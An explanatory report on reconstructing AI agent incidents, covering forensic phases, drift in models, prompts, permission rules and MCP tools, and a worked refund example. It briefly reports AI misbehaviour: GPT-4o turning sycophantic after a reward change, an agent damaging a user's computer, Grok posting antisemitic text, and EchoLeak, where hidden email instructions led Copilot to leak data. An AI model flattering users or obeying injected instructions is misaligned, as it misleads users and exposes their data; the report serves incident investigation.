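# Reconstructing AI agent incidents when models, policies and tools keep changing

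## Agent incidents and the task of reconstructing them

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as produce text. Agents write and run code, look up customers' orders, send email and make purchases, often with nobody watching each action. When an agent causes harm, someone has to find out what it did, why it did it and who could have prevented it. Incident reconstruction means piecing together that account from logs, configuration files, payment records and whatever else survives.

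Engineers have long reconstructed failures in ordinary software, as accident investigators have for aircraft. Agent incidents are harder to reconstruct because the model, its instructions, its permissions and its tools may all have changed by the time anyone investigates. Even if investigators could restore all of them, the agent might act differently when given the same input.

Many agent incidents have already been recorded. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) reports 695 incidents in which a real agent failed in its dealings with people, selected from two public databases holding 3,754 records, some of them duplicates. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an agent with remote access to its user's computer that altered the system until the computer was unusable.

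### Incidents and hazards

Researchers who study agent incidents often start from definitions that the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, published in May 2024. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. They list four kinds:

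- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of the laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" one of these harms, so a near miss is a hazard. Financial loss counts as harm to property, and harm from misuse counts whether or not anyone intended it. The definition of an incident sets no minimum size, but Perset and Aranda have a separate category for serious incidents.

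Ezell and colleagues apply these terms to agents, defining an agent incident as an event in which the use of an agent directly or indirectly causes harm. They discuss EchoLeak as an incident. It was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions in an email extract confidential data without any action by the user. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. If no attacker had used it before then, it was a hazard in the OECD's terms. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), some definitions of an incident include harm that never occurred and others exclude it. The distinction matters less to investigators than to people counting cases, because the methods for tracing causes are the same either way.

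Agent incidents are longer than failures in simpler AI systems, where a failure may come down to one input and one output. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent incident as unfolding over a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and uses of memory. Because an agent combines tools and data sources as it runs, the conditions behind an incident may never have existed during testing.

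### One step of an agent

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the sequence for Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's machine. Other agents differ in detail but follow much the same cycle.

1. The scaffolding, which is the code around the model, assembles the context: the complete text and data that the model receives for one response. In Codex this includes a system message, definitions of the available tools, instructions written for the particular model, a description of what the agent may do without asking, and the user's request.
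2. The model responds. It produces tokens (words or fragments of words) one after another, drawing each from a set of probabilities. The response is either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder.
3. If the model has requested a tool call, the scaffolding checks it against the policy, meaning the rules and permissions in force for the agent, and runs it if the policy allows.
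4. The scaffolding adds the tool's result to the context and sends the longer context back to the model.

The cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of calling another tool, which can take hundreds of calls. The transcript of a run is the ordered record of its inputs, reasoning, tool calls, results and outputs.

A transcript on the user's machine may still lack part of what the model received. OpenAI's server, not the Codex program, supplies the system message. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version that is partly encrypted, so later steps can depend on content the user cannot read.

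Policy can exist in several places at once. The restrictions that Codex places on its own command-line tool do not extend to tools from outside servers, which have to enforce their own limits. Terms also vary. Bolin and Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, call the scaffolding a "harness", while Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) uses that word for the instructions and guardrails under which the model operates. An investigator who asks a company for "the harness configuration" should check which of these it will send.

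Two runs of what looks like the same agent can differ in any of the parts below. The right-hand column uses a hypothetical agent that handles refunds.

| Part | What it is | A possible difference between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers a model learned in training | The provider has put a newer model behind the same name |
| Sampling settings | Controls on how the software picks each token from the probabilities | A higher setting makes unlikely choices more frequent |
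| System prompt | The developer's standing instructions to the model | Someone has reworded the paragraph on late returns |
| Scaffolding | The code that assembles the context and runs tool calls | A new release drops old messages sooner |
| Policy | Approval limits, filters and access rights | The agent may now pay larger sums unaided |
| Tools | The programs and services that the agent can call | A new version reports order dates in another format |
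| Memory | Notes that the agent keeps from earlier runs | The agent has stored a remark about this customer |
| Outside data | Whatever the tools fetch, such as orders, emails or web pages | The order's status has changed |

The other parts of an agent can matter as much as the model, though discussions of failures tend to focus on the model. Liu cites an early demonstration in which developers put GPT-3.5 into a loop that let it revise its work. With no change to its weights, its accuracy on a set of coding problems rose from 48.1% to 95.1%, higher than the stronger GPT-4 achieved in a single attempt.

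### An invented example: the $400 refund

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent that can pay refunds through a refund tool. The shop reaches its model through a model alias, a name the provider can point to a newer version without the shop changing anything. An approval limit sets the largest refund the agent may pay without asking an employee. On 3 March, the agent pays a customer a $400 refund that it should have refused.

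| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The refund tool moves from version 3 to version 4 |
| 2 March | The approval limit rises from $100 to $500 |
| 3 March | The agent pays the $400 refund |
| 10 March | The model alias moves to a newer model |
| 12 March | An employee edits the system prompt |
| 17 March | The refund tool moves to version 5 |
| 24 March | The investigation opens |

The shop lost money, so this is a small incident under the OECD's definition. If an employee had cancelled the payment in time, it would have been a near miss and therefore a hazard. The incident's boundaries are less clear. It could begin with the payment, the higher limit or the new tool. If the agent also wrongly paid ten other customers that week, the shop could count eleven incidents or one. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* lists the treatment of repeat occurrences as unsettled.

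Giving the agent the same customer message again on 24 March would test it with a newer model, an edited prompt and version 5 of the tool. Of the parts in the timeline, only the approval limit is the same as on 3 March. If the agent now refuses the refund, the cause could be any of these three changes or chance.

### What happened, what caused it, who is responsible

An investigation of the refund has to establish what the system did, why it did it, and who or what is responsible. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists these three questions together as the investigator's job. They require different evidence, but it is easy to slide from one to the next without noticing.

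Records can show what happened, such as whether the agent called the refund tool, with what amount, after which messages, and what the tool returned. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) studied the traces that OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, leaves on a computer. They keep the timeline of actions separate from any explanation of it, and treat linking actions to their origins as a later, interpretive stage. The timeline itself can be disputed. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that clocks on different machines disagree and that the people involved may hold different accounts of the same event.

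Finding the cause of the payment requires knowing what would have happened otherwise, which no log records. Ezell and colleagues sort possible causes into system factors (training, system prompt, scaffolding), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information available) and cognitive errors (observable flaws in how the agent took in information, interpreted it, decided or acted). They expect to find linked causes from all three categories. In the refund case, version 4 of the tool may have returned something misleading, the system prompt may have described the refund rules badly, and the agent may have misread the order. Under the old $100 limit, the request would have gone to an employee, who might have stopped it. All four factors may have contributed. The agent's reasoning trace, the text the model wrote while working towards the payment, may help show which of them mattered, but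 it may leave out things that shaped the decision.

Responsibility depends on duties, contracts and law, and on who could have prevented the harm. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ask who should answer for the failures in their experiments with agents. The candidates include the agent that carried out a request, the framework developers who gave it unrestricted access to a computer's command line, and the provider whose training left the model open to manipulation. Knowing the cause of a failure is not enough to decide who is responsible. Even if version 4 of the refund tool was at fault, responsibility might lie with the tool's vendor, with the shop for installing it untested, or with the manager who raised the limit a day later.

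Experimental evidence suggests that people mix the last two questions. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), participants judged how far a human and an AI had each caused a bad outcome. They put more of the cause on the AI when it had chosen the means itself, and more on the human when the human had set both goal and means. When the researchers swapped the two roles, participants consistently judged the human more causal, even for the same action. Since only the actor differed, these judgments probably include some view of who deserves blame. Investigators need to allow for this when they read witness statements about what "caused" a refund.

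### Four forensic phases, and a model that nobody can seize

Digital forensics, the discipline of recovering evidence from computers in a form that can withstand challenge, supplies a procedure. Dehghantanha and Homayoun divide it into four phases for AI systems:

- Collection: investigators identify and acquire the evidence, beginning with whatever will disappear soonest.
- Preservation: they keep the evidence in a state whose integrity they can demonstrate, and document who has handled it.
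- Analysis: they interpret the evidence to establish what happened and why.
- Reporting: they present the findings, with their uncertainty, to the managers, regulators or courts entitled to act on them.

*Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (Kent, Chevalier and colleagues, 2006), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives an older version with four phases: collection, examination, analysis and reporting. It differs only in treating integrity as a condition on the work rather than a separate phase. This suits evidence that does not change once an examiner has copied it.

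A disk is evidence of that sort. The examiner copies it and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that in practice changes if any part of the data changes. Years later, a second expert can recompute the hash to confirm that the copy is intact, then repeat the examination.

A hosted model runs on the provider's servers. The customer sends contexts and receives responses but never holds the model's weights, so it cannot give an examiner a copy. The provider may update or withdraw the model between the incident and the investigation. If it does, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun observe, the system no longer exists in the form that caused the harm. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines is better placed because it can hash and keep the weights.

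A provider can retire a model without destroying it. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company retired that model on 5 January 2026, and it retires old models because of the cost and complexity of keeping them publicly available. Anthropic has also committed to preserving the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. An outside investigator would still need the provider's cooperation to use them. The weights alone would not be enough to reproduce the original run, since the agent's behaviour also depended on its settings, its memory and the data it read that day.

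On 24 March, the shop can still copy its payment records and whatever logs it kept. It may find version 4 of the refund tool and the old system prompt in its code archive. It has no copy of the model that answered on 3 March, and the alias it used that day now points to a different model.

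## How models, prompts, rules and tools change under a running agent

The shop in the refund example made two of the five changes in its March timeline: it raised the approval limit and edited the system prompt. The model provider made another when it moved the alias, and the tool's vendor made the other two by releasing new versions. An operator (the person or company that runs an agent) can date its own changes from its own files, but to date changes made by others, it depends on what they announce.

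| Part | Who usually changes it | What the operator may be told |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model provider | An announcement or release note |
| Serving software (the programs that run the model on the provider's machines) | The provider or a cloud platform | Usually nothing, unless a fault comes to light |
| Default settings | The maker of the agent product | A release note or an on-screen notice |
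| System prompt | Whoever builds the agent | Often nothing, if that is another company |
| Scaffolding | Whoever builds the agent | A new version number and release notes |
| Policy | The operator writes the rules, but the scaffolding's maker decides how the program applies them | A release note about the program |
| Tool code and descriptions | The tool's publisher | A new version number, or nothing if the tool runs on a remote server |
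| Memory | The agent and its users, as they work | Nothing, unless the operator keeps dated copies |

Engineers call a change in a system's behaviour over time drift, whether or not its name or version number has changed.

### Claude Code, March and April 2026

In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained for weeks that it had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in late April, traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the model. The model's weights had not changed, nor had the API that other companies' programs use to call it. The faults also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, so some operators' own products may have had them too.

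| Change | In force | Models | Users affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those who kept the default |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those who resumed a session after more than an hour |
| Instruction to be brief | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Those using these models with the new system prompt |

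Effort is a setting for how much work the model does on a request. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, it affects how long the model reasons, how many files it reads, how much it checks and how far it goes before returning to the user. Anthropic lowered the default because the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared frozen. The company's tests had shown slightly worse results at medium effort, with much less delay on most tasks. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, said that users had been notified of the change in a dialog. One person replied that they had learned of it only when output quality collapsed, and that they had lost about a day's work as a result.

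The second change was meant to save money on resumed sessions. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history, so the model can see on later turns why it made earlier edits. Anthropic's servers also keep a temporary cache of the conversation, which makes each new turn cheaper. After a long break the cache is gone, and the servers must process everything again. Anthropic therefore decided to drop old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program also dropped it on every later turn, keeping only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current task was lost. Users saw the agent repeat itself, forget things and choose odd tools. The repeated deletions also kept the servers from reusing the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some people used up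 their allowances unusually fast.

The third change added an instruction to the system prompt to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more. Anthropic released it on 16 April alongside a new model, Opus 4.7, which tended to be wordy, but the older models received it too. A user who switched to Opus 4.7 that day therefore changed both model and prompt at once. The entries for that date in Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), its public release notes for Claude Code, cover dozens of items but do not mention the prompt change.

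By Anthropic's dates, only the first two of the three changes were in force together, from 26 March to 7 April. The third began six days after the company had fixed the second, though news coverage described all three as overlapping. On 1 April, a user on default settings who reopened the previous day's session could have had both problems, while a user who had chosen high effort and finished each job in one sitting would have had neither. Problems that varied in this way looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, and at first Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from ordinary user feedback.

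How often users encountered the bug depended on their habits. Its trigger, using a session that had sat idle for an hour or more, was rare in general but routine for the programmer Simon Willison. He had 11 such sessions open and estimated that he spent more time prompting in sessions like these than in new ones (Willison, 2026, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post named after Anthropic's).

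Anthropic's staff also used Claude Code, but often in a different build from the public one. Two unrelated experiments hid the deletion bug from them. One was a server-side experiment that ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested public builds. The faulty code had already passed human and automated review and several kinds of test, and engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The brevity instruction had gone through weeks of testing without a measured loss. Engineers found a 3% drop on one test, for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, only after they removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests.

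Most of this account rests on Anthropic's own records, which outsiders cannot inspect, but there is some independent support. Stella Laurenzo audited 6,852 session files and found that the agent had shifted from studying code before editing it to editing first, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. InfoQ also cites a Reddit user who reported that the brevity instruction was still present after Anthropic announced its removal. The phrases the user quoted differ from the word limits Anthropic published, so they may belong to another instruction.

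Stored sessions can also mislead. Cherny was responding to a claim that the depth of Claude's reasoning had fallen by about 67% by late February. He pointed to a display setting, introduced that month, that keeps raw reasoning out of the transcripts on users' machines. Cherny said the model still reasoned as before, but anyone measuring from those files would find less reasoning. Cherny also acknowledged a real change on 9 February, when Opus 4.6 arrived and began setting the length of its own reasoning.

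### When the model itself changes

In April 2025, OpenAI updated the weights of GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had already made five major updates to the model in under a year without changing its name. The April update made the model sycophantic, and it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this probably happened. In the later stages of training, the model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward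 signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and a small trial group of users liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. The company did not announce it in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, the name "GPT-4o" had referred to the earlier model, the updated model, and the updated model with a different prompt. Behavior also differed between users because of memory. OpenAI found that stored memories sometimes made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that they generally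 did.

Some operators guard against this by asking for a pinned version, a dated or numbered model name that is meant to keep serving the same model, but pins expire. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*, from 4 March 2026, lists the removal of Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from Claude Code on Anthropic's own API. Users who had pinned either model were automatically moved to Opus 4.6.

A model's output can also change while its weights stay the same, if the provider alters the serving software. In August 2025 Anthropic began sending some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs, and the responses got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* puts the initial share at 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change in how traffic was distributed increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, two days later. Two more faults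 began on 25 and 26 August, and one of them occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the diagnosis because they limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

### Grok's instructions

xAI's chatbot Grok answers users publicly on the social network X. In May 2025 it began raising an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. As Ezell and colleagues recount, xAI attributed this to a modified system prompt that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

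*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI edited Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend in 2025, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to other code brought deprecated instructions back into use. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and praise for Hitler. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI blamed the second change, which it said had been live for 16 hours.

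An investigator who compared successive versions of the published prompt would have found the weekend edit and could easily have stopped there. The old instructions came in through code, so the text the model received might not have matched the published file. xAI's explanation may well be right, but the timing alone does not rule out the weekend edit as a cause. Someone would have to run Grok with each change on its own to separate their effects.

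The incident then changed Grok's web search results. A week later, Willison (2025) recorded further prompt edits, this time to the newer Grok 4. When asked for its surname, the model had been searching the web and finding a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Anyone who repeats an agent's web searches after a well-publicised failure may retrieve coverage of that failure.

### Permission rules under new software

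The effect of an operator's policy can change while its text stays the same. Claude Code users, for example, can write rules that allow or deny particular commands. According to Anthropic's release notes, on 17 April 2026 Claude Code began applying deny rules even when the agent wrapped the forbidden command inside another, such as `sudo`, which runs commands with extra privileges. It also stopped treating rules that allowed the file-search command `find` as automatic approval for its options to delete files or run other programs. The day before, it had stopped requiring the user's approval for some read-only commands.

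These were mostly security improvements, but they mean that an investigator needs to know which version of the program applied the rules, as well as having a saved copy of them. In June, Anthropic (2026) extended an "auto mode", which replaces permission prompts with background safety checks, to customers who reach two of its models through other companies' cloud platforms. It also let organisations require an approved range of Claude Code versions, which narrows the range of versions that could have been running.

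### Tools that change after approval

Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. An MCP server offers tools, each with a description that the model reads to decide when and how to use it. Rewording a description can therefore change the agent's behaviour even if the tool's code stays the same.

In September 2025 an attacker changed the code of postmark-mcp, a package on the public software registry npm that let agents send email. The package used the name of Postmark, an email company that had nothing to do with it. The first 15 versions built up trust, and version 1.0.16 then added a blind copy of every outgoing email to an address the attacker controlled. SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* reports that the malicious addition was a single line and that the package had 1,500 downloads a week. ThaiCERT's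 *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September.

A user who had checked an earlier version and then accepted updates would have been running code they had never reviewed. The agent's transcript would probably have looked normal, because the package added the extra recipient after the agent made its request. A signature could have confirmed who published version 1.0.16, but not that it was safe.

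In that case the version number changed, but tools can also change without a new version number. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated the same calls to tools on 16 MCP servers over 77 days and found that seven tools drifted while every recorded server version stayed the same. That count excludes three other tools whose apparent drift came from the measuring equipment. An operator could not have detected the seven changes from server versions logged on each run.

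Public registries are of limited help in tracing changes to tools. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined 37,160 transitions between published versions of MCP servers and noted that the registry keeps no versions of the tool definitions. Estimates of how often tools change therefore depend on what researchers count. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed registry entries for 89 days and found that only 8.6% of servers ever rewrote their descriptions, according to the summary in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026). *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared the tools in successive releases and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1%. Users may not learn of these changes, because the MCP clients current in March 2026 gave no alert when a tool's definition changed, according to *MCP-38* (2026).

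### Which users received a change

Companies often release a change to some users before others, or only to some users, so the release date does not establish who was using the change.

For example, Anthropic says it lowered Claude Code's default effort level to medium on 4 March, while Cherny gives the date as 3 March. The release notes at the time named only Max and Team subscribers. When Anthropic raised the default again on 7 April, the notes in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.94* named Team and Enterprise customers and those using API keys or cloud platforms. Some of these groups had therefore been on medium effort although the March notes did not mention them. The April notes did not mention Max subscribers, who therefore could not learn from the release notes when their default had risen. Anthropic later wrote that all users had a high default or better, but its *Best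 practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* explains that existing users moved to the new model's higher default automatically only if they had never set the level by hand.

A withdrawal can also reach users at different times. When OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update, free users got the earlier model back overnight and paying users got it later on 29 April, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). Some people had also used the update before its release date, in OpenAI's trial.

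Even without a planned rollout, a fault can affect some customers and not others who are using the same model at the same time. During Anthropic's routing problem in 2025, about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-ups were likely to go there too. The share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted never exceeded 0.18% on Amazon's cloud platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

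In the refund case, the provider says it moved the alias on 10 March. If it moved customers in stages, the shop's requests may have begun reaching the newer model days later. If it first tried the newer model on a small share of traffic, that model may already have handled the request of 3 March. Statistical tests of a model's outputs can sometimes detect a switch of this kind, but we can't tell from the provider's announcement which model approved the $400.

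## Which records an investigator needs

Model providers commonly return the name of the model that answered each request. The shop could have saved a dated model name on 3 March with almost no effort, but by 24 March only the provider may still have it. Many other records of an agent's run are easy to save at the time and hard or impossible to recreate later.

### Records and the questions they answer

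Ezell and colleagues sort the evidence into activity logs, system documentation and access, and tool information. For each record, they note which kinds of cause it can help identify: system factors, contextual factors or cognitive errors.

| Category | Records | Question | Kinds of cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | System prompt | What standing instructions did the agent have? | System |
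| Activity logs | User prompts and external information | What did people ask for, and what did the agent read? | Contextual |
| Activity logs | Scaffolding logs | What did the surrounding code add, remove or block? | System |
| Activity logs | Reasoning traces, responses, actions, times and identifiers | What did the agent write and do, and when? | All three |
| System documentation and access | Documentation, change logs and artifacts such as scaffolding code | How did the developer build the agent, and what had changed? | System |
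| System documentation and access | Exact configuration, and access to the model | Can anyone run the agent again as it was? | All three |
| Tool information | Versions, instructions, permissions, stored data, state and errors | What could each tool do, and what condition was it in? | Contextual |

Ezell and colleagues would include only some of these records in an incident report: the exact model and system versions, non-sensitive settings, tool versions and redacted logs. Developers and operators would keep the rest in case an investigator asked for it. That includes the complete inputs and outputs of every component, such as filters and any second model that checks the first. It also includes the state of a tool before, during and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. If a tool's instructions are on a public web page, the report should link to an archived copy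 from the time of the incident.

Users hold some of the evidence, such as their browser settings and the permissions they gave the agent. Even a screenshot of every page a browsing agent visited may not show that the user accepted a data policy in an earlier session.

Public reports usually contain much less. The advisories on EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, don't reveal whether Copilot mistook the hidden instructions for the user's own or recognized them as suspicious and followed them anyway. Ezell and colleagues conclude that an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the reasoning traces to find out.

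Their list has no separate entry for the policy in force, which matters in the refund case because the approval limit had risen the day before. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a study of security in open agent systems, includes a sample log entry for a single tool call. The entry records the policy version that authorised the call and a hash of the context behind the decision. With such an entry, the shop could show that the agent paid the $400 under the new limit and had not bypassed the old one.

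### What OpenClaw leaves on a disk

To find out which files an agent's actions change, Gruber and Hilgert first read OpenClaw's source code to learn where it might store data. They then installed the program on a virtual machine (a simulated computer) running Debian Linux and copied the disk, copying it again after each action, such as setting up the agent or giving it a task. They used software to compare each copy with the previous one and list every file that had appeared, disappeared, or changed its name, contents or timestamps. Finally, they filtered out the operating system's own activity and checked the remaining files against the inputs they had given the agent.

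Gruber and Hilgert knew what had happened between any two copies, so they could match file changes to actions. Examiners can use the resulting catalogue on other machines, where they don't know what happened. Gruber and Hilgert sort the evidence into five groups, which they call planes.

| Group | What they recovered | What was missing or unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and cognition | Reasoning text, and a note of any change of model during a session | Reasoning that the provider had not returned |
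| Identity and configuration | Settings, earlier copies of the settings, and files describing the agent's persona | Tool descriptions as the model received them |
| Knowledge and recall | Daily notes, long-term memory and a profile of the user | Earlier versions of notes that someone had edited by hand |
| Communication | Messages with senders and times, and attached files | For some models, an exact record of what the user could see |
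| Actions and effects | Each tool call with its result, and a history of scheduled tasks | Short-lived records of tasks given to helper agents |

The session transcripts were the most informative source. OpenClaw writes each message, tool call and result to a file, and when a user deletes a session, the program only renames that file. To estimate the settings at a given moment, an examiner takes the latest copy of the settings saved before then.

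The program's log files last a much shorter time. Early in its startup, OpenClaw deletes logs more than 24 hours old, so an investigator who restarts the agent to see how it behaves could destroy evidence. In the researchers' tests, the logs listed the tools available to the model in particular runs, which other files did not reliably preserve. Investigators can also check the transcripts against the logs, since a tool call that appears only in the logs may mean that someone has edited the transcript.

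OpenClaw never stored the complete context that it sent to the model, but Gruber and Hilgert could approximate it in two ways. A session file sometimes listed the notes that OpenClaw had inserted into the context and the length of each, though this list could be missing or out of date. The transcript also recorded what the agent read from and wrote to its own files, so an examiner could rebuild earlier versions of some notes. The transcript would not include changes that the user made to a note in a text editor.

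These findings come from one version of OpenClaw on one operating system. The researchers did not examine working memory or network traffic, or test how long the traces survive. Other agents may leave fewer traces. An earlier examination of AutoGen, a Microsoft framework for groups of agents, recovered no reasoning traces or structured records of tool calls, according to Gruber and Hilgert. AutoGen had deprecated its runtime logging by then, but the examiners also had not counted reasoning traces among the evidence to look for.

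### Hidden and encrypted reasoning

OpenClaw can save only the reasoning that the model provider returns. Some models return their full reasoning as text. Gruber and Hilgert found that the providers of Claude and Gemini models returned summaries and encrypted data representing the reasoning. The researchers considered the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash informative, but a summary can omit the step that matters to an investigator.

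An operator also has good reason to keep the encrypted data, because the provider may be able to read it and a later attempt to continue the run may require it. Nobody outside the provider should count on decoding it, since Gruber and Hilgert list this as an unsolved problem. A version record should also note whether the transcript contains full reasoning, a summary or no reasoning. Otherwise, an investigator could take missing reasoning as a sign that the model acted without considering the question.

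An agent's reasoning is hard to recover from other records if nobody saved it at the time. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that saved program state does not, in general, allow a faithful reconstruction of that reasoning. In the refund case, the saved state might show that the agent had read the order and was about to call the refund tool, but not whether it had misread the order date or misunderstood the rule on late returns.

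### What to capture first

As a guide to what investigators should collect first, Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose an order of volatility for AI systems, adapted from an older one for ordinary computers. It runs from the most fleeting evidence to the most lasting:

1. The model's working state in the memory of the chips that run it, which the next request may overwrite.
2. The assembled context.
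3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit.
4. The agent program's working memory on its host machine.
5. Logs of requests and responses.
6. The document collections that the agent searches.
7. Saved traces of the agent's actions, and its memory.
8. The model's weights.
9. The training data and the records of how the developer trained the model.

By the time anyone notices a harmful action, the top three items are usually gone unless the operator arranged to record them. The order is therefore as useful for designing an agent as for investigating one. The shop cannot capture the 3 March context on 24 March, but it could have set up its scaffolding to save every context before sending it.

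After an incident, an investigator should first preserve the available evidence likely to disappear soonest. The shop would suspend automatic log deletion and copy the logs before restarting anything. Next, it would copy the agent's memory and the documents it searches, then export the agent's settings and code history. If the agent is still serving customers, each new conversation may change its memory, so the shop should copy the memory within hours.

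A particular product may not follow this order. Saved agent traces come seventh, below logs, but OpenClaw may delete its records of helper agents about an hour after creating them, while its logs last a day. An investigator should therefore check each program's deletion settings.

The ranking also describes how long the evidence exists, but an investigator may lose access to it sooner. Model weights rank near the bottom because they are stable, yet the shop lost access to the old model when the alias moved on 10 March. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a related difficulty, in which the party first harmed may hold logs and tool records while the provider holds the weights and training data that could best explain the behaviour.

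### A version record for the refund

A version record lists the exact version of every part of the agent used in a given run. The table below gives a full record for the refund, with invented values. The last column covers the case where the shop had logged only moving names, which can later point to different versions, such as "latest" for the refund tool and the alias for the model. A commit identifies one saved state of a program's code, and a rollout group is the set of users who received a particular variant.

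| Entry | Full record for 3 March | What the shop could recover on 24 March from moving names |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | Every model request and tool call, from 14:02:11 to 14:02:38 UTC | The time of the payment, from payment records |
| Model | Requested `support-model`; response named `support-model-2026-01-20` | Nothing: the alias now leads to a newer model |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, no seed, medium effort | The settings in its own code, but not the provider's defaults on that date |
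| System prompt | Hash `9c41…`, with the text saved under it | The old text, if the code archive has it |
| Refund tool | Version 4 | A likely version, from the vendor's release dates |
| Tool descriptions | Hash `b720…`, with the text saved under it | Nothing, unless the vendor still supplies version 4 |
| Scaffolding | Commit `e07b2d1` | A likely commit, if deployment logs survive |
| Policy | Revision 12, approval limit $500 | The current limit, and its start date if someone logged the change |
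| Memory | Copy of the notes loaded for this customer | Today's notes, which the agent may have rewritten |
| Outside data | The order record as the tool returned it | Today's order record, and old values if the database keeps them |
| Rollout group | Shop's own test group B; provider's group not disclosed | The shop's group, if it kept the assignments |
| Context | Hash of each complete context, with copies in a restricted store | Nothing |

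Temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens, and a seed is a number that fixes the starting point of its random choices.

The shop would lose the model's identity, the tool descriptions and the context completely, unless another company had kept them. Its code archive would help with other entries, but it shows when someone saved a change, not when the running agent began using it. A server that had not restarted since February could still have been running old scaffolding on 3 March. The full record avoids this problem because the running program logs its own commit.

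If a team pins the model version, it can fill in the model entry before the run begins. A team that uses an alias can log the dated name in each response, if the provider supplies one. It should log the name for every request, because a run that lasts several hours could start before a release and finish after it.

Hashes save space, but they can't replace the text they identify. If the shop had kept only the hash `9c41…`, it could check whether an old file was the right prompt, but could not recreate a lost one. It needs to save each version of the text once, and can then refer to that copy by its hash in thousands of records.

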